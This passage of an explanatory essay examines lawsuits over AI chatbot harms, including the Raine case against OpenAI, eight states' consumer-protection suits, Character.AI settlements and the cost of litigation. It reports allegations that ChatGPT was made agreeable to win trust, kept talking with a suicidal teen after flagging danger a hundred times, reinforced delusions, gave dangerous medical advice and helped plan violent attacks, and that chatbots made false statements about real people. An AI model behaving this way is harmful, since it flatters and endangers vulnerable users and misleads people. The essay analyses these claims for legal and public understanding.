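The hundred referrals support both sides. They show that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger, but they also suggest that it detected the danger a hundred times and continued the conversation. A court could reasonably ask why OpenAI had not designed it to do something else after the tenth referral.

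OpenAI's argument about cause is stronger than its argument about misuse. If Adam was already at serious risk, his parents have to show that the conversations made a difference, which is hard to prove because nobody can know what would have happened without ChatGPT. A company can make this argument without accusing him of breaking the rules. The misuse argument is weaker because "misuse" fits a criminal who tricks a chatbot into helping with a fraud better than it fits a boy who told it he wanted to die.

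### The states' lawsuits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it in eight state courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Kentucky has sued Character Technologies and that the states' notice in the company's bankruptcy case cites Kentucky's complaint.

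The eight states suing OpenAI allege that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. The suits rely on state consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

Under those laws, the states can avoid the question of whether a machine can lie. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of lying by calling ChatGPT safe. People at OpenAI wrote and approved its statements about safety, so a court can compare those statements with what the company knew at the time. Bird also accused the chatbot of "pretending to be their fake friend", which treats the chatbot itself as a deceiver, but she sued only the company.

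The phrase "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct", quoted in the title of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026), also describes the company's state of mind. To prove that part of their case, the states will need evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew and decided, which even the most shocking chat logs will not provide on their own.

OpenAI answered that it has built protections for different ages that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August. These measures may count in its favour, but the states could argue that OpenAI could have introduced them earlier.

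The complaints also come from eight elected officials, seven of them Republicans. That is a reason to wait for the evidence, though it does not make the allegations false. The financial threat is still real. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

Companies can change their products under pressure before any court rules. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, while lawsuits against it were still pending. It is impossible to tell how much of that decision was due to the lawsuits and how much to lawmakers, parents and bad publicity.

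### Which cases get this far

Most of these lawsuits involve a death or a severe injury, probably in large part because suing is expensive. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms in the Walters case, and Goldman suspects that two or more of them charged over $2,000 an hour. At that rate, Moffatt's damages would have paid for less than half an hour of one lawyer's time. Moffatt could afford to sue only because the tribunal is cheap and people can appear without a lawyer. The court record therefore can't show how common hurtful messages are, or how judges would treat the milder ones that make up most of the chat logs.

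Settlements distort the record further. A company can pay to end its most dangerous cases and fight the ones it expects to win, so final rulings come disproportionately from weak claims. The two American cases fit this pattern. OpenAI won a final ruling against a man who admitted he had suffered no damage, while Google and Character Technologies settled with Garcia after losing most of their arguments. Two cases are too few to prove the pattern, and defendants also settle to avoid publicity or legal fees. But because of the Garcia settlement, no appeal court reviewed Conway's view of speech, and no jury decided whether being humanlike makes a chatbot defective.

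Moffatt, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine used the chatbots themselves, while Walters and Holmen were the subjects of false statements. Unlike Dana's brother, none of them received a message that a system had sent in another person's name, so no judge in these cases had to decide whether to attribute such a message to the person whose name is on it or to the company whose software wrote it.
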